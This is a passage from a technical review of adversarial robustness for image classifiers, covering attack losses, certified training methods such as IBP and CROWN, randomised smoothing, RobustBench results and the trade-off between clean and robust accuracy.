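| ImageNet, 4/255 | 29.36% | 27.34% | 25.66% | 25.26% |

Changing only the loss in APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the measured accuracy by 0.8 points with ten classes, 4.7 with 100 and 2.0 with 1,000. The range of ambiguous cross-entropy values widens with the number of classes, which would suggest a larger effect with more classes, but the effect shrank from 100 classes to 1,000. The minimum-margin attack came within half a point of AutoAttack on all three networks, and on CIFAR-10 it took 2 minutes, compared with 104 for AutoAttack.

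Cross-entropy can give a stronger attack than the DLR loss. On one wide CIFAR-10 network, the attack with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 67.1%, while the one with DLR reduced it to 68.9%, so there is good reason to run both. BETA's close agreement with AutoAttack was also measured on adversarially trained networks. It is weak evidence of how BETA would do on a network with a distorted loss surface, where an attack that doesn't use gradients could matter more.

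### Can a surrogate rank classifiers?

An attack loss only has to separate right answers from wrong ones on a single image. Comparing two classifiers by their average loss under attack demands much more. Le and colleagues asked which losses always rank classifiers in the same order as their robust error does, for every finite dataset, every positive budget and every pair of measurable scoring functions. They proved that the only such losses have the form

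b_y + a·(zero-one loss), with a > 0,

where b_y is a constant that may depend on the correct label. This offset changes nothing, because the adversary cannot alter the labels and so every classifier receives the same total. The result covers the usual adversary, who can move each input by up to ε, and also adversaries who have to keep only the average movement within a budget.

The proof builds pairs of classifiers that any other loss would rank wrongly. Suppose there are two classes, and one classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every input. It makes no errors, and its average cross-entropy is 0.51. Another gives the correct class 0.99 on 90% of inputs and 0.4 on the rest. It gets 10% of inputs wrong, but its average cross-entropy is only 0.10. To prevent this, the loss must be the same for all right answers with a given label. A similar comparison shows that it must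 be the same for all wrong answers, since otherwise a few errors with very high loss could outweigh many with low loss. To extend the argument to attacks, Le and colleagues put the inputs far apart and keep the scores constant around each one, so that moving an input within the budget has no effect.

The ranking can be almost completely wrong. In the earlier ten-class example, suppose that no attack changes the scores. One classifier gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51 on 99% of inputs, and is certain and right on the other 1%. Its robust error is 99% and its average cross-entropy is 0.71. On every input, another classifier gives the correct class 0.11 and each other class slightly less. It makes no errors, yet its average cross-entropy is 2.21. Le and colleagues proved that such reversals exist at every budget, with a gap in robust error arbitrarily close to 100 percentage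 points. Their theorem covers cross-entropy, the margin and DLR losses, and the logistic, hinge and exponential losses.

It also covers the ρ-margin loss, which Frank and Niles-Weed proved to be adversarially consistent. With ρ = 1, a classifier that is wrong on 98% of inputs and has margins above 1 on the rest has an average loss of 0.98. A classifier with a margin of 0.01 on every input makes no errors but has a higher average loss, 0.99. This is compatible with consistency, which applies only as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, because the minimum here is 0 and both classifiers are far above it. Consistency therefore supports using a loss to train a classifier, but not using it to choose between two classifiers whose risks are both far above the minimum.

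The theorems allow arbitrary scoring functions, so they don't establish how often trained networks are misranked. Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other pretrained networks on the full test set. They report one reversal, in which the other network had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy under attack. These values came from a search for bad perturbations, so they are lower bounds on the worst case.

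For each of the eight pairs, they also found a single unaltered test image on which cross-entropy ranked the two networks in the wrong order. One network misclassified the image and the other classified it and every perturbed version in its candidate set correctly, but the first had the lower cross-entropy. Because they selected the images for this property, the eight cases prove that cross-entropy can misrank real networks on some data but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

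*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) offers some weaker evidence from small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. Adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies had similar average cross-entropy curves during a PGD attack. The number of attack steps before the first wrong label differed more clearly between them.

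## Can training minimise a proven upper bound on adversarial error?

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whichever loss the attacker maximises. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound calculated from the network's weights, so a low value proves that no attack within the perturbation budget can cause a high loss.

Robustness is usually very hard to prove for a network that wasn't trained to minimise a proven upper bound on adversarial error. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The network kept 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a leading verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not prove robustness for any of the first ten test images.

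### Interval bound propagation

The simplest upper bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces every number in the network with an interval that contains all the values the number could take within the budget:

1. Each input value xᵢ becomes the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε.
2. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, and its input intervals have centres c and half-widths r. The output intervals have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
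3. A ReLU turns an interval from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u).
4. At the output, subtracting the highest possible score of a wrong class k from the lowest possible score of the correct class gives aₖ, a lower bound on the margin over class k.

If every aₖ is positive, no perturbation within the budget can change the correct prediction. For training, the bounds replace the margins in the cross-entropy, which gives the verified loss

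L_ver = ln(1 + Σ e^(−aₖ)), summed over the wrong classes.

Cross-entropy falls as the margins rise, so L_ver is never below the worst-case cross-entropy. The average of L_ver divided by ln 2 is therefore an upper bound on adversarial error, as in the earlier bound for adversarial training, but here no attack has to find the true maximum. A high verified loss does not imply high adversarial error, because a robust network can still have one if the intervals are too wide.

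The intervals are often too wide because step 2 treats the inputs of a layer as if they could vary independently. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but if x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, IBP gives each term the interval [0.9, 1.1] and the difference the interval [−0.2, 0.2].

This can prevent a proof of robustness. For example, a network might have the margin ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and receive the input (1, 0.5). With a budget of 0.3, the first term lies between 0.9 and 2.1 and the second between 0 and 1.1, so IBP's lower bound on the margin is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2. The true minimum is 0.4, so the prediction is robust, but IBP cannot prove it.

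### Linear relaxations

A tighter method bounds each unit by linear functions of the previous layer instead of by constants. A ReLU whose input z is always positive simply outputs z, so the two terms in the first example become x − x and cancel exactly. If z can have either sign, with l < 0 < u, the output is curved and needs two straight lines. The line through the ReLU's values at l and u is an upper bound:

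ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l), with λ = u/(u − l).

Methods differ in their lower line. Wong and Kolter's 2018 relaxation uses λz, which is parallel to the upper line. CROWN, from the same year, uses 0 if −l ≥ u and z otherwise, because this choice usually fits more closely.

The algorithm then works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient, until only a linear function p·x + q of the input remains. The lowest value of this function within an ℓ∞ budget of ε is its value at the unaltered input minus ε‖p‖₁. In the second example, the method finds a lower bound of 0.35 on the margin, which is close to the true 0.4 and enough to prove robustness.

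Working backwards from every layer takes much more time and memory than IBP. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) reports that training a four-layer CIFAR-10 network with CROWN ran out of memory. A variant called CROWN-IBP needs less of both because it uses intervals for the middle layers and works backwards only from the output.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

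Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter bounds trained worse networks, the opposite of what one would expect. They trained the same architectures with each of five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured tightness on a single ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against the budget, so a higher number means a tighter relaxation.

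| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox (constant bounds only for ReLUs that could be on or off) | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

Training with IBP, the loosest relaxation, produced the best network in both columns. IBP also came first in three of the four other tests, and CROWN-IBP narrowly beat it in the remaining one.

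The cause must lie in the optimisation. hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, so it can certify any image that IBP can. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox could never give a lower certified accuracy than training with IBP. Jovanović and colleagues proposed two reasons why gradient descent does worse with the tighter bounds.

One problem is that some of the bounds jump as the weights change. Suppose a network outputs 1 + ReLU(z), where z = x + w, x lies between −1 and 1, and w is trainable. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line. When w is zero or slightly negative, that line is 0 and CROWN finds the correct minimum. When w becomes slightly positive, the line switches to z and the bound drops to nearly 0. The gradient on one side of the jump does not reflect this drop. CROWN-IBP's bound also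 jumps in this way, and hBox's jumps where a ReLU becomes active for every allowed input.

The other reason is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of a change in the weights. The Wong and Kolter bound has no jumps, but the slope λ is a ratio that depends on the weights, and the bound multiplies such ratios together across layers. If the first layer's weights move a distance t along the gradient, the IBP bound is piecewise linear in t, while the Wong and Kolter bound is a ratio of polynomials in t. In a network with five layers of 100 units, the degree of those polynomials could be as high as about five billion in the worst case. Functions of this kind can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

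The best evidence for the effect of jumps is an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP. They widened every interval by 1.5 at each end before each ReLU, and the trained MNIST network reached a certified accuracy of 77.3%. They then widened the intervals by varying amounts up to 1.5, which made the bound tighter but added jumps. Certified accuracy rose to 79.6% with few jumps but fell to 11.3% with very many, about what a network gets by labelling every digit the same. When the widening was only 0.01, the jumps did no harm. Jumps can therefore ruin training, but their effect depends on their size and number.

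They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but none of the repaired versions beat IBP. Using a fixed lower line, for example, made CROWN continuous but much looser.

A bound's tightness on an ordinary network may also be a poor guide to how well it works in training, because training changes the network. Melis and colleagues cite a finding that IBP training produces a network with tighter interval bounds, while training with other relaxations does not tighten theirs. IBP training also leads to lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, they list 67.49% for IBP training, compared with 88.67% for their own adversarially trained network.

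### Losses between the two bounds

Adversarial training gives better clean accuracy and IBP gives provable robustness, so recent methods combine them. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, studied losses that move continuously from the loss under attack, L_adv, to the verified loss as a parameter α goes from 0 to 1. The simplest, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

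L_α = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_ver.

A second version, CC-IBP, averages the margins before applying the cross-entropy. A third, Exp-IBP, multiplies powers of the two losses, L_adv^(1−α)·L_ver^α. SABR, an earlier method in the same family, applies IBP to a small box around the attacked image, and the size of the box plays the role of α.

When α is below 1, the average need not be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Dividing it by α does give an upper bound, because L_ver is at most L_α/α, but at α = 0.01 that bound is 100 times the average. The guarantee therefore comes from running a verifier on the trained network. De Palma and colleagues used a verifier that combines linear relaxations with a search over cases and can prove robustness where IBP alone fails.

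The table compares MTL-IBP with the best earlier results found for IBP. TinyImageNet has small photographs in 200 classes, and ImageNet64 is ImageNet with its images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | IBP, clean | IBP, certified | MTL-IBP, clean | MTL-IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.06% | 56.18% | 80.11% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94% | 34.97% | 53.35% | 35.44% |
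| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.40% | 19.92% | 37.56% | 26.09% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 15.96% | 6.13% | 20.15% | 12.13% |

The gains were large at small budgets, where the best α for CIFAR-10 was between 0.001 and 0.01. At those values the loss was almost entirely the adversarial training loss, with just enough IBP to make the network verifiable. At 8/255 the best α was about 0.5, and certified accuracy hardly improved.

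Earlier researchers had assumed that a combined loss works best when it is close to the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this by estimating the worst-case loss with a verifier on 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images. The α that gave the best network at 2/255 made the training loss higher than this estimate, while the best α at 8/255 made it lower. The three losses they compared, MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and SABR, did about equally well once each had a suitable α. So the accuracy of the approximation seems to matter less than having a parameter to tune.

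Tuning also explains part of the apparent progress. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned old and new methods with the same automated search. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 2/255, CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy rose from a published 71.52% to 76.78%, and its certified accuracy from 53.97% to 59.86%. The newer losses still performed better at this budget. At 8/255, plain IBP reached 35.35% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP 35.27%, although MTL-IBP's clean accuracy was about three points higher. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that progress at larger budgets had stalled.

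They followed the common practice in this field of tuning on the test set, which inflates the results. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search on a separate validation set, the trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy were almost always worse.

Melis and colleagues changed the adversarial part of the loss instead. Their method, AD-CERT, trains the network to give the same probabilities on an attacked image as an adversarially trained "teacher" gives on the clean one. Cross-entropy with a single correct label keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target, which Melis and colleagues suggest makes the loss smoother. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack. The certified network had 53.69% and 36.69%, and the verifier proved it robust on 35.84% of images. A perfect verifier could therefore add at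 most 0.85 points to this network's certified accuracy. The larger loss came in training, which left clean accuracy about 20 points below the teacher's.

### Networks with a built-in bound

Another way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the scores can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. If a network's class scores are L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, its prediction cannot change within a distance of

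(highest score − second-highest score)/(L√2).

The factor √2 appears because the gap between two scores can change by up to √2 times the distance the list of scores moves. If L = 1 and the gap is 0.3, the certified radius is 0.21, or about 54/255. Calculating the radius takes one pass through the network.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid L for the whole network. In an ordinary network this product is usually far too large to be useful, so designers give every layer a constant of 1, often with orthogonal matrices, which preserve length. The network still has to learn large margins. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a hinge loss for this, max(0, √2·L·ε − m), where m is the margin on the clean image. The loss reaches zero once the image is certified at ε, and training needs neither an attack nor interval bounds.

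Lipschitz networks used to do poorly on large datasets. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to two billion parameters by using updates that keep the matrices orthogonal and replacing convolutions with shifts of features between neighbouring positions. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

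### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no bound on the network at all. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy with a base network, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if the base network gives this answer with probability at least p > 1/2, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

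R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

The proof covers the worst base network that is consistent with p. Moving the input by a distance d shifts every noisy copy by d. In the worst case, the base network's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move, and the probability of the answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This probability stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than R.

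The method works with any base network, including ones far too large for a verifier, but p has to be estimated by sampling. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen confidence, and large radii need many samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. The same result with 100,000 copies raises the radius only to 1.91. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

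### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table gives leading results for certificates that do not rely on sampling. SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz network for the ℓ∞ norm, dates from 2022 but still has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

| Data | Budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21% | 65.08% |
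| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned (Kaulen and colleagues) | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| CIFAR-10, with extra generated images | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0% | 22.4% |

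The high ℓ2 figures do not mean that those networks are more robust. An ℓ2 budget of 36/255 limits the total length of the perturbation. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by about two thirds of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every value to change by eight steps. The two ImageNet rows also describe separately trained networks, so the clean accuracy in one row does not apply to the network with the larger radius in the other.

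### What a certificate promises

A certificate for an image proves that the prediction stays the same under every perturbation within the budget, but not that the prediction is right. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network that is confidently wrong can have a certificate for its wrong answer. Certified accuracy counts only the certified test images that the network also labels correctly. Checking this requires the true labels, which aren't available for a new image in use, so the certificate then guarantees only that the prediction is stable.

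The certificate also covers only the stated norm and budget. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 70.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, but 21.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. This doesn't contradict the certificate, because the attack could move an image about twelve times the certified ℓ2 distance.

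An image without a certificate may still be robust, because the bound may be too loose or the verifier may have run out of time. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

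## How robust are networks trained with these losses?

The leading network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard classifies 93.68% of clean test images correctly, and 73.71% when AutoAttack can change every pixel value by up to 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' original network reaches 87.14% and 44.04% on the same test. But progress on the leaderboard has stalled. Bunzel (2026) noted in *VanillaBench* in July that the leaderboard's newest network dated from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) named the same leading network in June.

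The table compares the leaders with earlier networks. The CIFAR-10 accuracies come from RobustBench. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, list those for ImageNet.

| Data and budget | Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, 36 million parameters | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10, 46 million | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
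| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10, 46 million | TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, 366 million | TRADES with 300 million generated images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, 26 million | Ordinary | 76.52% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, 26 million | Adversarial training, 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, about 200 million | Adversarial training after learning to fill in masked images | 78.62% | 59.68% |

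Two networks outside these standings score higher. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Its training used TRADES and 50 million generated images. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy for a transformer with one billion parameters, trained on more than a billion images.

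Adversarial risk is the sum of ordinary error and boundary error, which is the identity behind TRADES. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, ordinary error was 12.9% and boundary error was 43.1%. For the current CIFAR-10 leader, they are 6.3% and 20.0%, so an attack still turns a correct prediction into a wrong one on one image in five.

AutoAttack can also overstate robustness. Bunzel's ranking by raw AutoAttack accuracy puts MeanSparse, a variant of the leader, first with 75.28%. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the hidden layers, which interferes with gradients. When attackers replaced the affected gradients with an approximation, its accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the leader's. Another network's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under perturbations computed on a different network. To limit such problems, Croce and colleagues accept only defences that have usable gradients,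 no randomness and no optimisation loop. Even so, the leaderboard includes four defences from 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracies below 1.4%.

### Loss, data and scale

One route through the CIFAR-10 leaderboard divides the 29.7-point improvement since Mądry and colleagues into four steps:

1. Stopping adversarial training early and doubling the network's width raised robust accuracy from 44.04% to 53.42%.
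2. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues reached 57.14% with TRADES, a larger network, smoother activation functions and weight averaging.
3. Adding 50 million generated images to the training of a network of that size raised it to 70.69%.
4. A still larger network and 300 million generated images brought it to 73.71%.

Only the second step changed the loss, and it changed several other things too. The split is rough because training length and data augmentation also varied, but the largest gain came with the generated images.

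Most of the leading entries use TRADES, so we can compare networks that differ mainly in size and data. The table gives their robust accuracy.

| Generated training images | PreActResNet-18, 11 million parameters | WideResNet-28-10, 36 million | WideResNet-70-16, 267 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, 2021 | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million, 2021 | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 or 50 million from a better generator, 2023 | no entry | 67.31% | 70.69% |

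Using a hundred times as many images added about two or three points. The better generator added about four more points with fewer images, so the quality of the images seems to matter more than their number. The largest network scored about seven and a half points higher than the smallest in each of the first two rows.

Changing the loss has had much smaller effects. WideResNet-28-10 networks trained with one million generated images by three methods with different losses had robust accuracies of 60.73%, 60.97% and 61.04%. Their clean accuracies varied more, from 87.33% to 88.61%. With 20 million better images, modifying the divergence in TRADES raised robust accuracy by 0.42 points, similar to the gain of 0.6 to 0.7 points from the smooth adversarial comp-sum loss. Weight averaging, which tests the network with a running average of its weights instead of their final values, can have a larger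 effect. It raised robust accuracy from 61.56% to 62.54% in a pair of entries that differ only in this respect.

With 500,000 extra images, MART beat a TRADES-based method by 1.9 points under PGD. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, the leaderboard's MART network has 56.29% robust accuracy and its TRADES-based one has 59.53%. Both are WideResNet-28-10s trained with extra data. Much of MART's apparent advantage therefore came from adversarial examples that PGD missed.

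Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the generated images by training the same transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. With only the real training images, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With half the images generated, these rose to 93.3% and 71.3%. With only generated images, they were 94.4% and 73.6%. The best mixture, 90% generated, was only 0.2 points more robust than generated images alone. The generator had learned from the CIFAR-10 training set, so it added no outside photographs. It probably helped by giving the network too many different images to memorise.

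Longer training and a larger network also helped. The base-size transformer had 71.31% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Tripling the training time added 1.2 points, and using a larger transformer added 0.9. Training the larger transformer for 10,000 epochs added 3.7 points.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small changes of architecture had a significant effect, especially replacing a transformer's first layer with a few convolutions. Wang and colleagues made training at scale practical by using small images and one-step attacks for most of it, then finishing with full-size images and three-step attacks. Using three-step attacks in the first phase as well did not improve a smaller test network. The finishing phase raised accuracy under PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%. Training with one-step attacks alone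 had failed for Mądry and colleagues, but here one-step attacks were enough for most of the training.

None of this tests the consistency theorems, because these networks are far from the minimum of their surrogate loss. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70% on the clean CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, whereas ordinary networks often give it 95% or more. At 65%, the cross-entropy is 0.43 before any attack. If that were the average worst-case loss, dividing it by ln 2 would give an upper bound of 62% on adversarial risk, far above the leader's measured 26%.

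### Robust overfitting

Running adversarial training for longer often harms test accuracy, as Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020. Longer ordinary training rarely does much harm. In their learning curves for adversarial training, robust test accuracy climbs slowly, jumps when the learning rate is first reduced, and peaks soon afterwards. It then declines for the rest of training, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. The standard adversarial training run in the earlier comparison with BETA follows this pattern.

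Robey and colleagues attribute the decline to the mismatch between the attack's loss and the classification error. Training with BETA, which avoids the mismatch, almost eliminated the decline.

But the mismatch affects training images as much as test images, so it could explain why a network is not very robust, though not why robustness keeps improving on the training set while declining on the test set. That gap suggests the network is memorising its training images, including how to resist the particular perturbations found around them.

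The results with generated data support this explanation. Wu and colleagues used TRADES, whose attack maximises a divergence rather than the margin, so the mismatch remained. Robust accuracy still rose when they trained for three times as long, even though they tested the last checkpoint rather than the best one. If the mismatch were enough to cause robust overfitting, robust accuracy should have declined even with the extra data.

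It is still unclear why BETA succeeds. Its perturbations may be more varied and harder to memorise because it searches separately for each wrong class, or it may fit the training set more slowly. Comparing BETA with standard adversarial training when both have the same accuracy on attacked training images could test the second explanation. A simpler test would use only two classes, where the mismatch disappears in theory. If robust overfitting still occurred, the mismatch could not be necessary for it.

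### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that some data force a choice between clean and robust accuracy. In their toy model, an input has one strong coordinate and many weak ones. Suppose the strong coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 95%, and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each of 3,071 weak coordinates follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.054 times the label. A single weak coordinate predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all of them predicts it with 99.9% accuracy.

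An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.108 can shift the mean of every faint coordinate from 0.054 to −0.054, or the reverse. This lowers the accuracy of the classifier that averages them to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

No classifier can combine the two advantages. After the attack, the faint coordinates look exactly like those of the other class, so an attacked input with a correct strong coordinate is indistinguishable from a clean input of the other class with a wrong one. The strong coordinate is correct in 95% of attacked inputs and wrong in only 5% of clean inputs, so each percentage point of clean accuracy gained by classifying those clean inputs correctly means losing 19 points under attack. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times the clean error, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust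 accuracy.

The argument assumes that no robust pattern predicts the label correctly more than 95% of the time. Photographs probably do contain such patterns, since people recognise what photographs show without relying on faint textures. In 2020, Yang and colleagues also found that CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are at least 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Twice the budget of 8/255 is only 0.063, so a classifier could in principle label every training image correctly under every perturbation within the budget. This doesn't show that training can find a classifier that also does this on new images.

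Adversarially trained networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that three sizes of a transformer reached between 80.4% and 82.7% clean accuracy on ImageNet after ordinary training. The adversarially trained versions on RobustBench are 7.7 to 8.9 points lower. Bunzel compared robust networks with published results for ordinary networks of the same architecture. The robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

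Bunzel's larger headline gaps, up to 29.5 points on average, compare robust networks with the best ordinary network of any kind, so they combine the accuracy lost to robustness with the effects of different architectures and data. Even the comparison meant to exclude extra data uses CoCa's 91.0% accuracy on ImageNet as its reference, and CoCa was trained on billions of images from outside ImageNet.

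More data has reduced the cost and, at least in one experiment, made the usual trade-off weight almost irrelevant. In the original TRADES experiments, raising β traded clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a transformer with 50 million generated images:

| | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
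| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Raising β from 2 to 3 increased robust accuracy by only 0.09 points and reduced clean accuracy by 0.86 points. Above β = 3, both fell. A weight chosen for a small dataset can therefore be a poor choice for a large one.

Combining networks can also recover clean accuracy with little loss of robustness. On CIFAR-100, the top single network on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. An ensemble that mixes the outputs of a robust and a non-robust network has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy.

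The CIFAR-10 leader is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 in the first table. This gap understates how much adversarial training still reduces clean accuracy, because the leader is ten times as large and was trained on far more images. A fair comparison would train the same large network on the same generated images without attacks.

### How much of the error is unavoidable?

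Optimal transport can give a lower bound on adversarial risk that applies to every classifier. For each input, g is the lowest probability that a classifier assigns to the correct class anywhere within the adversary's budget. Two or more inputs with different labels conflict if the adversary can move them all to the same point. The classifier's class probabilities at that point add up to at most 1, so the values of g for the conflicting inputs do too. The largest possible average of g under these limits is the best accuracy that any classifier can guarantee, if it may choose its answers at random according to its probabilities.

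*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* extends this method to cross-entropy and other convex losses. For the usual fixed budget, the limits on g stay the same, but the method now minimises the average of −ln g.

Suppose three equally likely inputs, A, B and C, belong to different classes. A conflicts with B and with C, but B and C do not conflict with each other. The lowest adversarial risk is 1/3, which a classifier attains by getting A wrong and B and C right. This figure alone implies that the average worst-case cross-entropy is at least −ln(2/3), or 0.41. The true minimum is 0.64, attained when g is 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B and C. It is higher because setting g to 0 for A would make A's cross-entropy infinite. If a network trained on these inputs had an average worst-case loss of 0.7, only about 0.06 of it would be due to poor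 training.

The number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of classes, but ignoring the larger ones only removes limits on g, so the resulting lower bound is still valid. For example, if three inputs of different classes can all reach one point, the true minimum risk is 2/3, while checking only pairs gives a bound of 1/2. The paper reports tighter lower bounds for cross-entropy in simple experiments.

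For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these bounds are zero on the training set, because images from different classes are too far apart to conflict. Some error on new photographs could still be unavoidable, since a finite sample may contain no conflicts by chance. The concentration-based estimates discussed earlier were compatible with an adversarial risk as low as 6.3%.

These calculations all assume that a perturbed image keeps its true label. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the current CIFAR-10 leader, questioned this in 2024. They showed people the AutoAttack images that had fooled the network, and estimated that human accuracy under such attacks would also level off near 90%. Some of the images no longer clearly showed the object named by the original label. The study was small, but CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so a change of 8/255 could plausibly make an ambiguous image look like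 something else.

If about 10% of the test images are unfair in this way, roughly 16 points of the leader's 26-point error are still unexplained. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves relating robust accuracy to computing power, which also levelled off near 90%. They concluded that getting much closer to that limit by scaling current methods would be impractical.

### Language and multimodal models

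Models that match images with text may have no fixed list of classes, so adversarial training needs a different loss. For images from the web, Wang and colleagues used a contrastive loss, which compares each image with all the captions in a batch and is low when the image matches its own caption much better than the others. The attack changes the image to raise this loss, and the image network learns to restore the match while the text network stays fixed. The loss is a surrogate for the error of choosing the wrong caption, much as cross-entropy is a surrogate for the error of choosing the wrong class.

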